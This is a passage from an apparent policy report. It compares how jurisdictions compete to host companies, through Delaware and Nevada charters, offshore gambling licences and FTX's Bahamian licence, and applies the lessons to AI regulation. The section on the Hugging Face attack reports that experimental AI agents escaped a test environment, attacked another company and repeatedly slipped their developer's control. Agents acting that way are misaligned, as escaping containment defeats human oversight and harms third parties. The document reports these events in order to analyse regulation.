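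Standard Oil shows how charter competition can hurt outsiders. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered the Ohio company to leave the Standard Oil trust, which controlled most American oil refining. New Jersey had recently begun to let companies own shares in other companies, and in 1899 the group reorganised around a New Jersey corporation. New Jersey collected the charter fees, while customers nationwide paid any monopoly prices.

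Federal competition law broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Two years later, New Jersey's governor, Woodrow Wilson, tightened the state's own laws, and Delaware used the opening to attract New Jersey's companies, as the law firm Foley recounts. The state reform mostly moved charters elsewhere, but a company could not escape federal law by registering in another state. Standard Oil's New Jersey corporation survives as ExxonMobil, which moved its legal home to Texas on 1 July 2026 after 144 years, according to *ExxonMobil Left New Jersey for Texas* (Walter, 2026).

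Most company law today does much less damage of this kind, because the injured cyclist doesn't depend on Delaware for compensation. El Salvador's AI law differs because Article 19 limits what victims can recover from a developer. Investors would price that limit as a benefit even if it increased total harm.

### The evidence from share prices and accounts

Robert Daines provided the best-known evidence for Delaware in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001). He compared several thousand listed companies between 1981 and 1996 using Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. After controlling for size, industry, profitability and other differences, Daines found that investors valued Delaware companies more highly, typically by a few percent. Delaware companies were also more likely to receive takeover bids.

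The advantage didn't last. Guhan Subramanian extended the data to 2002 in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) and found it only among small companies, and only until 1996. The larger companies, which made up 98% of his sample by size, showed no Delaware effect in any year from 1991. Better companies may also prefer Delaware, so it's hard to attribute even the early premium to its law.

Both sides had assumed that states were competing for charters. Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, argued that no state except Delaware stood to earn much from charters or was seriously trying to attract them. A new competitor would have to build courts and a body of precedent before it earned anything, and its politicians would see little of the benefit. If that was right, Delaware in 2002 had few active rivals, though companies could still choose to incorporate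 in their home states.

In 2001 Nevada raised its company fees and freed directors and officers from most personal liability to shareholders unless they committed fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law. Michal Barzuza argued in *Market Segmentation* (2012) that Nevada was trying to attract companies that wanted weaker rules than Delaware could offer. On this view, states can divide the market, with one selling respectable law and another protection for managers.

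Barzuza and David Smith tested this in *What Happens in Nevada?* (2014). Companies with Nevada charters were 30–40% more likely than others to publish accounts they later had to correct. Much of the gap seems to come from careless or dishonest managers choosing Nevada, though they found some evidence that its law also made reporting worse. In the same year, Dain Donelson and Christopher Yust found that the 2001 change had lowered the value of Nevada companies. Ofer Eldar disagreed in 2018, arguing that lenient law can raise the value of small companies with few institutional investors, because lawsuits are a heavy expense for these companies.

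The studies therefore don't settle whether competition helps shareholders on average. None of them measured injuries, pollution or other harm to outsiders, so even a large Delaware premium would not have shown that competition produces safe companies. Nevada's record is the most worrying part of the evidence for AI, because a host with lenient rules may attract few developers, but those few may need supervision more than most.

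### Delaware, Texas and Nevada since 2024

In January 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery cancelled a $56 billion pay package that Tesla's shareholders had approved for Elon Musk. The judge found that Musk had effectively controlled the negotiations and that Tesla had misled shareholders about them. Musk responded by moving Tesla's incorporation to Texas, as The Texas Tribune (2026) recounts. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025, but Tesla stayed in Texas.

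Texas and Nevada had by then improved their offers to managers. Texas opened a specialised business court in September 2024. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 29, lets listed companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, which can be set as high as 3% of the stock, before they can sue directors on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be $30 billion. Nevada companies can protect directors and officers from liability for some breaches of loyalty, which the shareholder adviser ISS says most other states do not allow.

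Delaware answered with Senate Bill 21, which became law on 25 March 2025. It covers deals between a company and the shareholder who controls it, such as when a founder sells the company another of his businesses. For most such deals, Delaware now protects directors and the controlling shareholder from lawsuits if either an informed committee of independent directors or the independent shareholders approve. Delaware's courts had required both for the strongest protection. The law also limits which internal records shareholders can inspect.

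Critics called the law the "Billionaire's Bill", according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. A Clearway Energy shareholder who was challenging the company's $117 million purchase from its controlling shareholder argued that the law unconstitutionally restricted the Court of Chancery and wiped out existing claims. The state's Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument on 27 February 2026 (Cooley, 2026).

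The number of companies leaving Delaware has been small but is growing:

- **Large listed companies.** Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) found that Delaware gained four through moves between states in 2022–2023 and lost eleven between January 2024 and June 2025.
- **All announced moves to Nevada and Texas.** Anderson counted 36 in 2025 and 29 by early July 2026, including ExxonMobil and the computer maker Dell.
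- **New corporations.** Verstein, in *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census*, found that Delaware chartered about 30% more in 2025 than in 2024, while the national total stayed flat.

The last figure matters because private companies provide about two-thirds of Delaware's charter revenue. Andrew Verstein's data can't show that the new law caused the increase, which began before lawmakers announced the law. But the data rule out a general departure of companies from the state.

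Most of the listed companies that proposed to leave between January 2024 and March 2026 were technology firms run by their founders or a controlling shareholder, according to Foley. The range of companies leaving may be widening. In *The State of US Reincorporations*, Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt found that such shareholders were behind only 29% of moves in the second half of 2025, compared with 55% that spring.

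Delaware has thus lost some listed companies and changed its law to keep the rest. If fifty companies that each paid $250,000 a year left, Delaware would lose $12.5 million, well under 1% of its charter revenue. Yet its legislature rewrote an important part of its company law within weeks of the bill's introduction. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the statute for the state, says the bill's supporters stressed the need to protect that revenue. Delaware's response is much clearer evidence that a threat to leave worked than the fight over California's AI bills.

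It is harder to say whether standards have fallen. All three states have made life easier for managers and controlling shareholders, as Cary and Bebchuk would have predicted. Supporters think Delaware's judges had become too unpredictable and see the new law as a correction. Shareholders seem less worried than Cary would have been. Nolledo and colleagues report average support of 86% for proposals to move in late 2025, although the four that failed all involved Nevada. ISS and its rival Glass Lewis opposed ExxonMobil's move because it would make lawsuits harder, but 71.3% of votes were in favour.

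Texas may change course. It elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, in November 2026, and the Newsday column *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026) predicted a weaker position for technology executives there. Texas governors appoint the business court's judges for two-year terms, compared with twelve years for Delaware's Chancery judges, so Hinojosa can influence the Texas court without repealing any statute.

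The Cayman Islands shows that a jurisdiction can attract a company's charter and very little else. It was the legal home of 109 of the 200 companies that listed on American exchanges in the first half of 2026, compared with 57 for Delaware, according to *IPOs* (2026). More than half of the 200 were shells with no business of their own, set up to merge with a private company later. Shells in the Cayman Islands often move to Delaware when they find a company to merge with.

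### What two states required of OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. It later put its business in a for-profit subsidiary. In 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's control of that business, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California became involved. The Delaware attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in this case meant all of humanity. The California attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state, even by nonprofits chartered elsewhere.

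OpenAI dropped the original plan and proposed a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the nonprofit's control. The two states accepted this in October 2025 on several conditions, which Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
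- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its safety information.
- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

A separate agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's control or mission, or to moving its headquarters out of California. The state can hire experts to review such changes at the nonprofit's expense, and senior managers must be available to meet state officials every quarter.

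The duty to ignore profit on safety questions is unusually strong, since directors of an ordinary benefit corporation only have to balance the public purpose against shareholders' interests. But most of the people who apply OpenAI's rule sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the restructuring, reports that a year after the deal, only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors were not also on the company's board. One of the two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, had joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second such director. Another critic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

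The attorneys general also had interests besides safety. OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed leaving California during the negotiations, though the company said it had no such plans. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) shows that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, listed a promise that OpenAI would stay among the concessions. The agreement mentions jobs and tax revenue. This shows why a state that houses a developer may hesitate to press it hard, though it doesn't prove that Bonta traded safety for jobs.

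### After the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

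The October 2025 conditions had not prevented this. The nonprofit's safety committee had authority over model development as well as releases, so it could have demanded better containment. In its agreement with California, OpenAI had also promised the state timely information about its operations. California now says the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

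California sued on 16 November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply regardless of where a company is chartered. Delaware had served its own subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Alabama had also served one, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office, although OpenAI is neither chartered nor headquartered there. Delaware, the charter state, was one of several governments that could investigate, and it had no obvious advantage over the others once the harm had happened.

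### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic has been a Delaware public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021. Its stated purpose is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic chose this arrangement, which Delaware law permits but does not require.

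xAI started in Nevada in 2023, also as a benefit corporation, but had given up that status by May 2024, as CNBC later reported. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and listed its own shares that June with a Texas charter.

| Developer | Legal home | Special duty to the public | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware | On safety, directors consider only the mission | The nonprofit and two attorneys general |
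| Anthropic | Delaware | Directors balance profit, the people affected and the stated purpose | Shareholders with a large enough stake; the trust can replace directors it elected |
| xAI | Nevada, under a Texas parent | None since it dropped benefit status | Nobody |

The shareholder requirement makes Anthropic's legal duty weaker than it sounds. Under Delaware's statute, only investors who own at least 2% of a private benefit corporation can sue its directors for striking the wrong balance. Someone harmed by an Anthropic model could sue over the injury under ordinary law, but couldn't enforce the company's promise to benefit humanity. A majority of shareholders can also vote to drop benefit status, unless the charter makes this harder.

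### How far a charter state can influence safety

When no charity controls a company, the charter state influences safety mainly through shareholder lawsuits. In 2015 ice cream from Blue Bell, a Texas company with a Delaware charter, caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder sued the directors, and in 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed because the board seemed to have had no system for monitoring food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar case over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million in 2021. An AI developer's directors could face the same kind of claim if they never asked how the company contained dangerous test models.

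These lawsuits protect outsiders only indirectly. In the Boeing case, the directors' insurers paid the company, not the families of the dead. The recent changes also make such cases harder to bring. Shareholders used internal company records to build both complaints, and Delaware has now narrowed access to such records. In Texas, a 3% threshold would stop nearly every small investor from suing. Nevada's liability shield covers directors who were merely careless about oversight.

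Delaware could instead require every frontier developer to put safety ahead of profit, as it did for OpenAI. But Anthropic's directors and shareholders could then vote to reincorporate in Nevada while keeping the laboratory in San Francisco. OpenAI had less freedom to leave because the attorneys general were protecting charitable assets, which California could still have reached under a new charter. A new host such as the Isle of Man would have even less power than Delaware to impose such a duty, because it would lack the trusted court and century of precedent that give companies a reason to stay in Delaware.

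## Who protects customers abroad? Online gambling licences

Company charters mostly affect shareholders and managers. Online gambling is a closer match for AI services, because small jurisdictions license companies whose customers nearly all live abroad. Those customers can lose their deposits or become addicted, and they have no vote in the jurisdiction that issued the licence.

### What a gambling licence gave a company

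The first internet casino opened in 1995. By 2009 most online gambling companies were based in small places such as Antigua, Costa Rica, Malta and the Isle of Man, according to Wohl (2009), in *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute*. The business was cheap to start. An American resort casino could cost $300 million to build, while one online casino cost $1.5 million and had 17 employees.

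A licence made a company legal where its staff and servers were. It also helped the company open bank accounts and take card payments, because banks usually want proof that a casino is legal somewhere. Finally, it let the company argue that it was legal abroad. A Maltese casino could tell German players that EU law let it serve the whole Union, and many players had no reason to doubt it.

Tax was an attraction too. In 1999 the British bookmaker Victor Chandler moved to Gibraltar, a British territory on Spain's southern tip, so that its customers could avoid a deduction of about 9% on their bets. Britain abolished its tax on bets in 2001 and taxed bookmakers' gross profits at 15% instead. Kanbur and Keen's model predicts roughly this when a small neighbour undercuts a large one. The cut didn't keep the industry in Britain for long, since William Hill and Ladbrokes moved their online sports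 betting to Gibraltar in 2009.

The hosts differed a lot in what they asked of companies and in how much trust they received from larger countries. Until 2014, for example, Britain kept a "white list" of trusted places outside Europe's single market, and companies from those places could advertise to British gamblers.

| Host | Residents, roughly | Advertising in Britain before 2014 | What set it apart |
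|---|---|---|---|
| Alderney | 2,000 | Yes, on the white list | Companies could mix players' deposits with their own money if they disclosed it |
| Isle of Man | 85,000 | Yes, on the white list | Companies had to protect players' deposits |
| Gibraltar | 35,000 | Yes, treated like an EU country | Low taxes attracted large British bookmakers |
| Malta | 570,000 | Yes, as an EU member | A 2023 law shields companies from some foreign judgments |
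| Curaçao | 155,000 | No | Private companies sold most licences until a reform in 2024 |
| Antigua and Barbuda | 95,000 | Yes, on the white list | It sued the United States over access to American gamblers |

### Antigua against the United States

In 2001 Antigua had 93 licensed gambling organisations with 1,900 employees, and the industry became its second-largest employer after tourism. Many of the customers were American. The US Justice Department considered online gambling illegal in the United States even if the company was abroad, and in 1998 prosecutors charged 21 people connected with offshore sites. One of them, Jay Cohen, who ran an Antiguan betting site, returned home to fight the case and was sentenced to 21 months in prison.

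Mark Mendel, a lawyer in Texas, learned of Cohen's case. He argued that the United States had opened "other recreational services" to foreign companies when it signed a world trade agreement on services in 1994. Antigua hired him and filed complaint DS285 at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in March 2003.

Antigua largely won. In April 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a country could restrict online gambling to protect public morals. But it found that the United States hadn't shown that it treated foreign companies equally, because some American companies could take online bets on horse races. The United States left its laws as they were and lost again in March 2007. It then announced that it would withdraw the 1994 commitment, which no WTO member had ever done in response to a ruling.

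Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, nearly three times its annual economic output. The United States put the loss at $500,000. The WTO's *Decision by the Arbitrator* (2007) set the figure at $21 million. In Wohl's account, two methods first put Antigua's lost revenue at $304 million and $196 million a year. The arbitrator lowered these to $164 million and $128 million because Antigua had been losing business to other hosts in its region. It then counted only horse racing, about 11% of all gambling. With an allowance for growth, the estimates came to $23 million and $18 million, which the arbitrator averaged and rounded up.

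The award let Antigua suspend American copyrights, patents and trademarks up to that value, for example by selling Hollywood films without paying the studios. It didn't oblige the United States to pay anything. Intellectual Property Watch's *Antigua To Retaliate Against US By Suspending IP Rights Protection* (2013), published when the WTO gave its formal permission, explained that Antigua had too little trade in services to retaliate in that sector without hurting itself. Antigua has sought a settlement instead. It has good reason to hesitate before selling pirated American films, since a third of its tourists come from the United States.

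In 2017 Antigua said the United States owed it about $200 million and had offered about $2 million, according to *US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO* (New, 2017). A year later Antigua's ambassador gave the loss as $315 million, or $21 million a year for fifteen years. Jamaica Observer (2025) reported that Antigua had still received nothing, and Amsterdam News reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration was also refusing to pay.

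When the United States withdrew its commitment, it made concessions mainly to larger economies. It promised the EU, Japan, Canada and Australia continued access to markets such as warehousing and technical testing. A small jurisdiction that hoped to use trade law to get its AI developers into a large market would probably fare no better than Antigua did.

### Full Tilt Poker and the Alderney regulator

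Full Tilt Poker, one of the world's largest poker sites, held its main licence from Alderney, one of the Channel Islands. It continued to accept American players after Congress banned payments for illegal online gambling in 2006. On 15 April 2011, US prosecutors unsealed charges against the founders of Full Tilt and two rivals. Prosecutors later said that at the end of March Full Tilt owed its players about $390 million and had about $60 million in the bank.

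Alderney's rules had made such a shortfall easier to hide. Companies had to tell players whether they mixed deposits with their own operating money, but they didn't have to keep the two separate. An official told Casino City that Full Tilt had not broken its licence by mixing the money, because it had disclosed that it did so (*Full Tilt didn't violate license by commingling funds*, 2011). Full Tilt also had to report the funds that covered players' balances, and the regulator found that it had continuously reported money that was not available (BBC, *Alderney Commission to hold review following Full Tilt*).

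The Alderney Gambling Control Commission blamed the shortfall on theft by a third party and secret seizures of money by US authorities, and said Full Tilt had concealed both. The commission's director traced the problems to about four years earlier. The commission suspended Full Tilt's four licences in late June 2011, more than ten weeks after the American charges. This stopped new losses but could not restore the money already lost. The commission revoked three of the licences in September.

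The commission then asked Peter Dean, a former chairman of Britain's Gambling Commission, to review its conduct. Card Player's *Alderney Regulation 'Appropriate' in Full Tilt Poker Saga* reports that he found the commission had fulfilled its statutory duties and that its system was comparable to those of other well-regarded places. He may well have been right, which is worrying because it means a regulator can do everything its law requires and still miss a $330 million gap if the law lets a company hold its customers' money and report on itself.

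PokerStars, one of the two rivals, faced charges on the same day but held an Isle of Man licence. It had kept players' deposits separate, as the island required, and repaid its American customers within weeks. The Isle of Man and Alderney are both small British dependencies that compete for the same companies, so the difference between their rules mattered more here than their size.

Most of Full Tilt's players eventually got their money back too, but it came from PokerStars, not Alderney. In 2012 PokerStars settled its own case with the US government and took over Full Tilt's assets. It agreed to pay the government $547 million, part of which went to Full Tilt's American players, and to make $184 million available to players elsewhere.

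Alderney doesn't seem to have lost much business at first because of the scandal. The island issued its 100th gambling licence in 2012, and its head of e-commerce said the affair had done no damage, according to Card Player's *Alderney Defends Full Tilt Poker Regulation*. His claim is weak evidence because he was promoting the island, but the new licence is some evidence that a host can survive a serious failure. The earlier calculation of an AI host's incentives assumed that a scandal might drive away a sixth of its other business, which could overstate the deterrent.

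### Why Britain stopped relying on foreign regulators

Britain's white list was a one-way form of *mutual recognition*, in which one jurisdiction accepts another's licences. Its members were the Isle of Man, Alderney, Tasmania, and Antigua and Barbuda. Their companies could advertise to British customers without a British licence, as could companies from Gibraltar or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Hosts therefore had a reason to keep their standards high enough to stay on the list. But the British regulator couldn't set conditions for an Alderney company or fine it, and removing Alderney from the list would have punished every careful company on the island.

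The Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Draft Gambling (Licensing & Advertising) Bill* also said that companies abroad were not necessarily paying a fair share towards regulation or the treatment of problem gambling. The government responded with a *point-of-consumption rule*, which requires a company to hold a licence from the place where its customer is. Parliament passed it in May 2014. Since 1 November 2014, any company that sells online gambling to people in Great Britain has needed a licence from the Gambling Commission, even if it has no staff or servers there.

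A tax on the same principle followed a month later, at 15% of the profits from British gamblers. Before the change, a company that made £100 million a year from British customers could save nearly £15 million a year by moving from London to Gibraltar. Afterwards it owed the same tax whether it was based in London or Gibraltar.

Gibraltar's gambling association challenged the tax, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. In June 2017 the court treated gambling sold from Gibraltar to Britain as trade within a single member state, so the EU's freedom to provide services didn't apply. Wery (2017), in *Jeux en ligne*, thought this might tempt some companies to move to Malta. Gibraltar nevertheless kept a large gambling industry. The British rule ended one form of regulatory arbitrage, but Gibraltar still had other attractions, such as skilled staff and low company taxes.

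### Malta's shield against foreign judgments

Malta's gambling companies served players across the EU, often without a licence from the player's own country. Courts in Austria and Germany began to treat these unlicensed gambling contracts as void. If a player in Vienna lost €20,000 at a Maltese casino with no Austrian licence, an Austrian court could order the casino to return the money. If the casino refused to pay and had no assets in Austria, the player would have to ask a Maltese court to enforce the order. Under the EU's Brussels I bis Regulation, the Maltese court should normally do so without reopening the case.

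In June 2023 Malta enacted Bill 55, which requires Maltese courts to reject a foreign judgment against a Maltese gambling company if the judgment treats as illegal a service that is legal under Maltese law. Investigate Europe's *EU citizens lose out as Malta regulatory 'sledgehammer' protects gambling giants* cites a lawyer for players who said parliament passed the bill in three weeks with the opposition's consent. In February 2025 Malta's Court of Appeal refused to enforce two Austrian judgments, according to Malta Business Weekly's *Gaming industry under growing EU pressure*.

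The European Commission opened a case against Malta on 18 June 2025. EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Procedure Against Malta for Non-Compliance* (2025) reports the Commission's argument that Malta was undermining trust between EU courts and discouraging foreigners from suing in Malta. The Malta Gaming Authority's *MGA Statement following Letter of Formal Notice on Article 56A* responds that the law isn't a blanket ban and merely confirms a "public policy" exception already in the EU regulation.

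The CJEU decided four related cases in 2026:

- **15 January.** A player who sues a foreign casino's directors over unlicensed gambling can in principle rely on the law of the country where the player lives. The case concerned an Austrian player and a Maltese company in liquidation, as Mondaq's *CJEU Clarifies Applicable Law For Online Gambling Torts* explains.
- **16 April.** An EU country may ban online games that Malta has licensed, and its residents may sue for the return of their losses (CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-440/23* (2026)).
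- **21 May.** When a creditor asks a court to freeze a company's bank accounts in other EU countries, the court should take Malta's law into account, according to Degiorgio, in *Maltese Legislation Prohibiting The Enforcement Of Foreign Judgments Is A Relevant Factor*.
- **19 November.** The court declined to rule on Bill 55 itself (Goldsmith (2026), in *ECJ sidesteps ruling on compatibility of Malta's Bill 55 with EU law*).

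In the November case, an Austrian company that finances players' lawsuits had sued its own lawyer for advising it that Maltese courts couldn't apply Bill 55. The Austrian court therefore had to decide whether the advice was careful, which it could do without knowing whether the advice was correct.

The court's adviser on the case, Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou, had recommended this outcome in April but also gave his view of the law. According to the CJEU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-683/24* (2026), he found Bill 55 "manifestly incompatible" with the EU's rules on judgments. He wrote that a Maltese gambling licence is in principle valid only in Malta and in countries that choose to recognise it. He also noted that Malta's government calls the industry "essential" to the economy, but said this doesn't justify refusing to enforce judgments. His opinion doesn't bind the court,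 so the law is still in force more than three years after Malta passed it.

Romano argued that companies can trust Delaware because it depends on their fees. Malta's dependence on gambling companies makes it reliable for them in much the same way, but in Malta's case the arrangement harms foreign customers.

Austria can press the companies without waiting for the EU to act. It plans to end its online gambling monopoly and license several companies from October 2027. Applicants would have to pay back taxes and honour final court judgments in favour of players, the Maltese newspaper Illum reported in November 2026. They would also have to stop any unlicensed business in Austria by the end of 2026 and stay out of the market for nine months. A company that owes players €30 million would probably pay if it expected to earn €20 million a year in Austria, but would probably leave if it expected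 to earn €1 million a year.

The finance committee of Austria's parliament approved the draft gambling law on 24 November. But Austria cannot adopt it before 7 December because Malta had already lodged a formal objection under an EU procedure for draft rules, according to *Malta Opinion Delays Austria Gambling Law Into December* (Tupikova, 2026).

### Where Curaçao's operators went

For years Curaçao, a Caribbean island in the Kingdom of the Netherlands, let a few private companies with "master licences" sell sub-licences to casinos. Thousands of betting sites operated this way with little supervision, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Curaçao Overhauls Gambling Regulation After Years of Criticism* (2025). The system resembled Hadfield and Clark's market for private regulators, except that no government seriously checked the results. Master-licence holders earned fees from the casinos they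 were supposed to supervise, and a strict holder risked losing those casinos to a rival.

Curaçao's parliament replaced the system in December 2024 by 13 votes to 6. A public regulator, the Curaçao Gaming Authority, now issues every licence, keeps a public register and enforces rules against money laundering. Curaçao Chronicle notes that the island wanted a better international reputation, but had also committed to the Netherlands to make changes under a reform package, the *Landspakket*. The Netherlands had tied financial support during the pandemic to these reforms, so financial pressure from a larger state explains part of the change.

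In November 2023, before the law had passed, people from Curaçao's corporate-services industry heard at a meeting that Costa Rica, Kahnawake (a Mohawk territory in Canada) and Anjouan (an island in the Comoros, off East Africa) were courting the island's casinos. One participant complained of "pirates on the gaming coast", according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Online gambling jurisdictions exploit Curaçao's loss of unique selling point* (2023). Legarithm, a company that sells help with licences, now advertises Anjouan as the faster and cheaper option in *Curacao Gambling Regulation Overhaul*, at about €17,800 a year and a wait of four to eight weeks. It also offers a 30-day plan for moving there from Curaçao.

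Some operators have probably taken such offers. Cedric Pietersz, a supervisory director of the Curaçao Gaming Authority, said in January 2026 that it had always been clear that stricter rules and higher fees would drive some companies away (Curaçao Chronicle (2026)). By July some companies serving Latin America were considering other hosts, according to an industry analysis described in Curaçao Chronicle (2026).

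There seems to be no public count of how many of Curaçao's former licensees have moved to other jurisdictions. Comparing licence totals would be misleading. If Curaçao went from 500 sub-licences to 200 licences and Anjouan gained 300, fewer than 300 companies might have moved, because some of the 500 might have closed or merged, and some of Anjouan's 300 might be new or might also have kept a licence in Curaçao.

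The reform may therefore have improved Curaçao's own standards more than it protected gamblers. Careless companies have the most reason to move, and a player whose casino moves to Anjouan benefits little from stricter supervision in Curaçao. The result resembles the split Barzuza described between Delaware and Nevada.

Even after reforms, a host jurisdiction can be a hard place for a foreign customer to recover money. A Belgian player asked to withdraw his balance of about €71,000 from a Curaçao casino. The casino refused because he had opened a second account, which its terms prohibited, and in January 2020 it returned only his last €5,850 in deposits. A foundation that represents gambling victims initially won the case for him, but an appeals court in Curaçao reversed the decision in August 2026 (Curaçao Chronicle's *Curaçao Appeals Court Sides With Online Casino in €65,000 Gambling Dispute*).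 The court may have read the casino's terms correctly, but the dispute had taken more than six years and was decided on the other side of the Atlantic from the player's home country.

### From casinos to AI services

Customers of a paid chatbot, like those of an online casino, open an account, pay by card and send every request to the company's servers. Their country can therefore regulate chatbots with the tools used on online casinos, by requiring a licence, telling banks to refuse payments or ordering internet providers to block the site. The EU's AI Act already applies to companies abroad that sell in the EU. Gambling suggests that this approach works well on companies that want to stay in a large market, but less well on those content to serve customers who get around the block.

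Malta's law also makes El Salvador's liability shield look somewhat more important. Someone who wins damages in Texas from a developer that keeps its money in El Salvador has to ask a Salvadoran court to enforce the order. That matters little for a frontier developer with offices and bank accounts in several countries, but it could matter a great deal for a small company that has moved everything there. A country could adapt Austria's plan by requiring companies that want to return to its market to pay old judgments before selling new models.

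A regulator that accepts an AI developer's own account of its safety tests is in the same position as Alderney, which accepted Full Tilt's account of its cash before the company failed. The Isle of Man's rule worked because it kept players' money out of the operator's reach. The closest equivalent for AI might be an outside laboratory that runs the tests itself, though a model's behaviour is much harder to verify than a bank balance.

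Blocking is harder when people can download a model. Every bet at an online casino passes through its servers, and every deposit through a bank. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it at home without paying anybody or opening a website. A country could ban the main download sites from offering the model, but people could still share copies.

Blocking also can't stop harm that needs no local customer. An Anjouan casino can't take an Austrian's deposit unless that person opens an account, but an AI service in Anjouan with no Austrian users could still help a customer in another country break into a hospital's computers in Graz. Licensing every AI service sold to Austrian residents and blocking all the others would not protect the hospital from that attack.

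## Can a small regulator supervise a global firm? Crypto licences and data protection

Alderney's regulator relied on what Full Tilt told it. A more suspicious regulator would have checked the bank accounts, but that takes staff, and the accounts may belong to a sister company abroad. Regulators of crypto exchanges, where people trade and store digital currencies such as bitcoin, face both problems. The exchanges have customers nearly everywhere, and since about 2017 several small jurisdictions have competed to license them. Ireland's data protection authority has a similar task in supervising Meta, Google and OpenAI.

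### FTX moves to the Bahamas

The Bahamas has about 400,000 people and a long history in offshore finance. In 2020 its parliament passed the Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act, which requires crypto exchanges to register with the Securities Commission of The Bahamas. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, was then based in Hong Kong and soon began looking for a jurisdiction with clear rules. It set up a Bahamian subsidiary, FTX Digital Markets, in July 2021 and had a licence by 10 September.

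The *First Interim Report and Accounts of the Joint Provisional Liquidators* (2023) says the subsidiary, FTX Digital Markets, may have had 2.4 million customers in over 230 jurisdictions, six times the population of the Bahamas. It had 83 employees and gave a sister company $256 million to buy homes and offices in the country, equal to about 2% of a year's national output. Few governments would find it easy to be strict with an investor of that size.

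Investors who sued after the collapse alleged that FTX and Deltec, a Bahamian bank, had helped weaken the 2020 law. Christina Rolle, the commission's executive director, called this "absolutely untrue", Hartnell reports in *‘Absolutely untrue’ DARE influenced by FTX, Deltec*. She said her staff hadn't heard of FTX when they were working on the law, and that a Deltec executive had only taken part in the normal consultation.

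### What the commission could see

The licence covered FTX Digital Markets, one company in a group of more than a hundred. Its parent was in Antigua, and Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned, had no Bahamian licence. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Register of Digital Asset Businesses* (2022) lists FTX Digital Markets' two directors as Bankman-Fried and Ryan Salame, who had come from Alameda.

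A regulator who read only the accounts of the subsidiary it licensed would have seen a solvent business. The subsidiary's balance sheet dated 5 October 2022, five weeks before the collapse, showed assets of $396 million and debts of $298 million, but it left out the crypto on the exchange. The liquidators found that $5.6 billion had gone from the subsidiary's custodial accounts to its parent and $2.1 billion to Alameda, although these transfers might have paid for legitimate withdrawals.

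The commission would have learned more from bank records, because the liquidators found few controls to separate customers' money from the company's own. Its examiners don't seem to have visited FTX. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Examinations Report* (2026) counts no on-site examinations of digital asset companies in 2021 or 2022, and two in 2023. That count excludes desk reviews, so the commission may have studied FTX's paperwork. Seven full-time examiners covered these companies along with securities firms, fund managers and corporate service providers. The commission had 15 examiners by the end of 2025 and plans to have 30 by the end of 2026.

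An inspection might have missed the fraud too, since experienced investors with far more money at stake missed it. But a strict rule helped customers of FTX's Japanese subsidiary. Japan required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own, so these customers could withdraw theirs from February 2023, while most others waited until 2025. The Isle of Man's rule had protected PokerStars' players in the same way.

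### Eight days in November 2022

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published a leaked balance sheet showing that Alameda held much of its wealth in FTT, a token that FTX had issued. FTX customers rushed to withdraw their money. Rolle asked Bankman-Fried for a meeting on 8 November, and he replied, "Hey! I'm pretty pressed for time", according to her affidavit, which Hartnell quotes in *‘FTX Bahamas chief confessed to fraud’*.

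The next morning she asked in writing how many clients the subsidiary had, what their assets were worth and whether it kept those assets separate from its own. The first two were requests for current figures, but a regulator should know the answer to the third before it grants a licence.

Later that day Salame told Rolle that clients' assets might have gone to Alameda, without the clients' consent, to cover its losses. Only Bankman-Fried and two colleagues had the codes to move the assets. Rolle asked the police that same day to investigate. On 10 November the commission suspended the licence and got a court to appoint a liquidator. The rest of the group filed for bankruptcy in the United States the next day.

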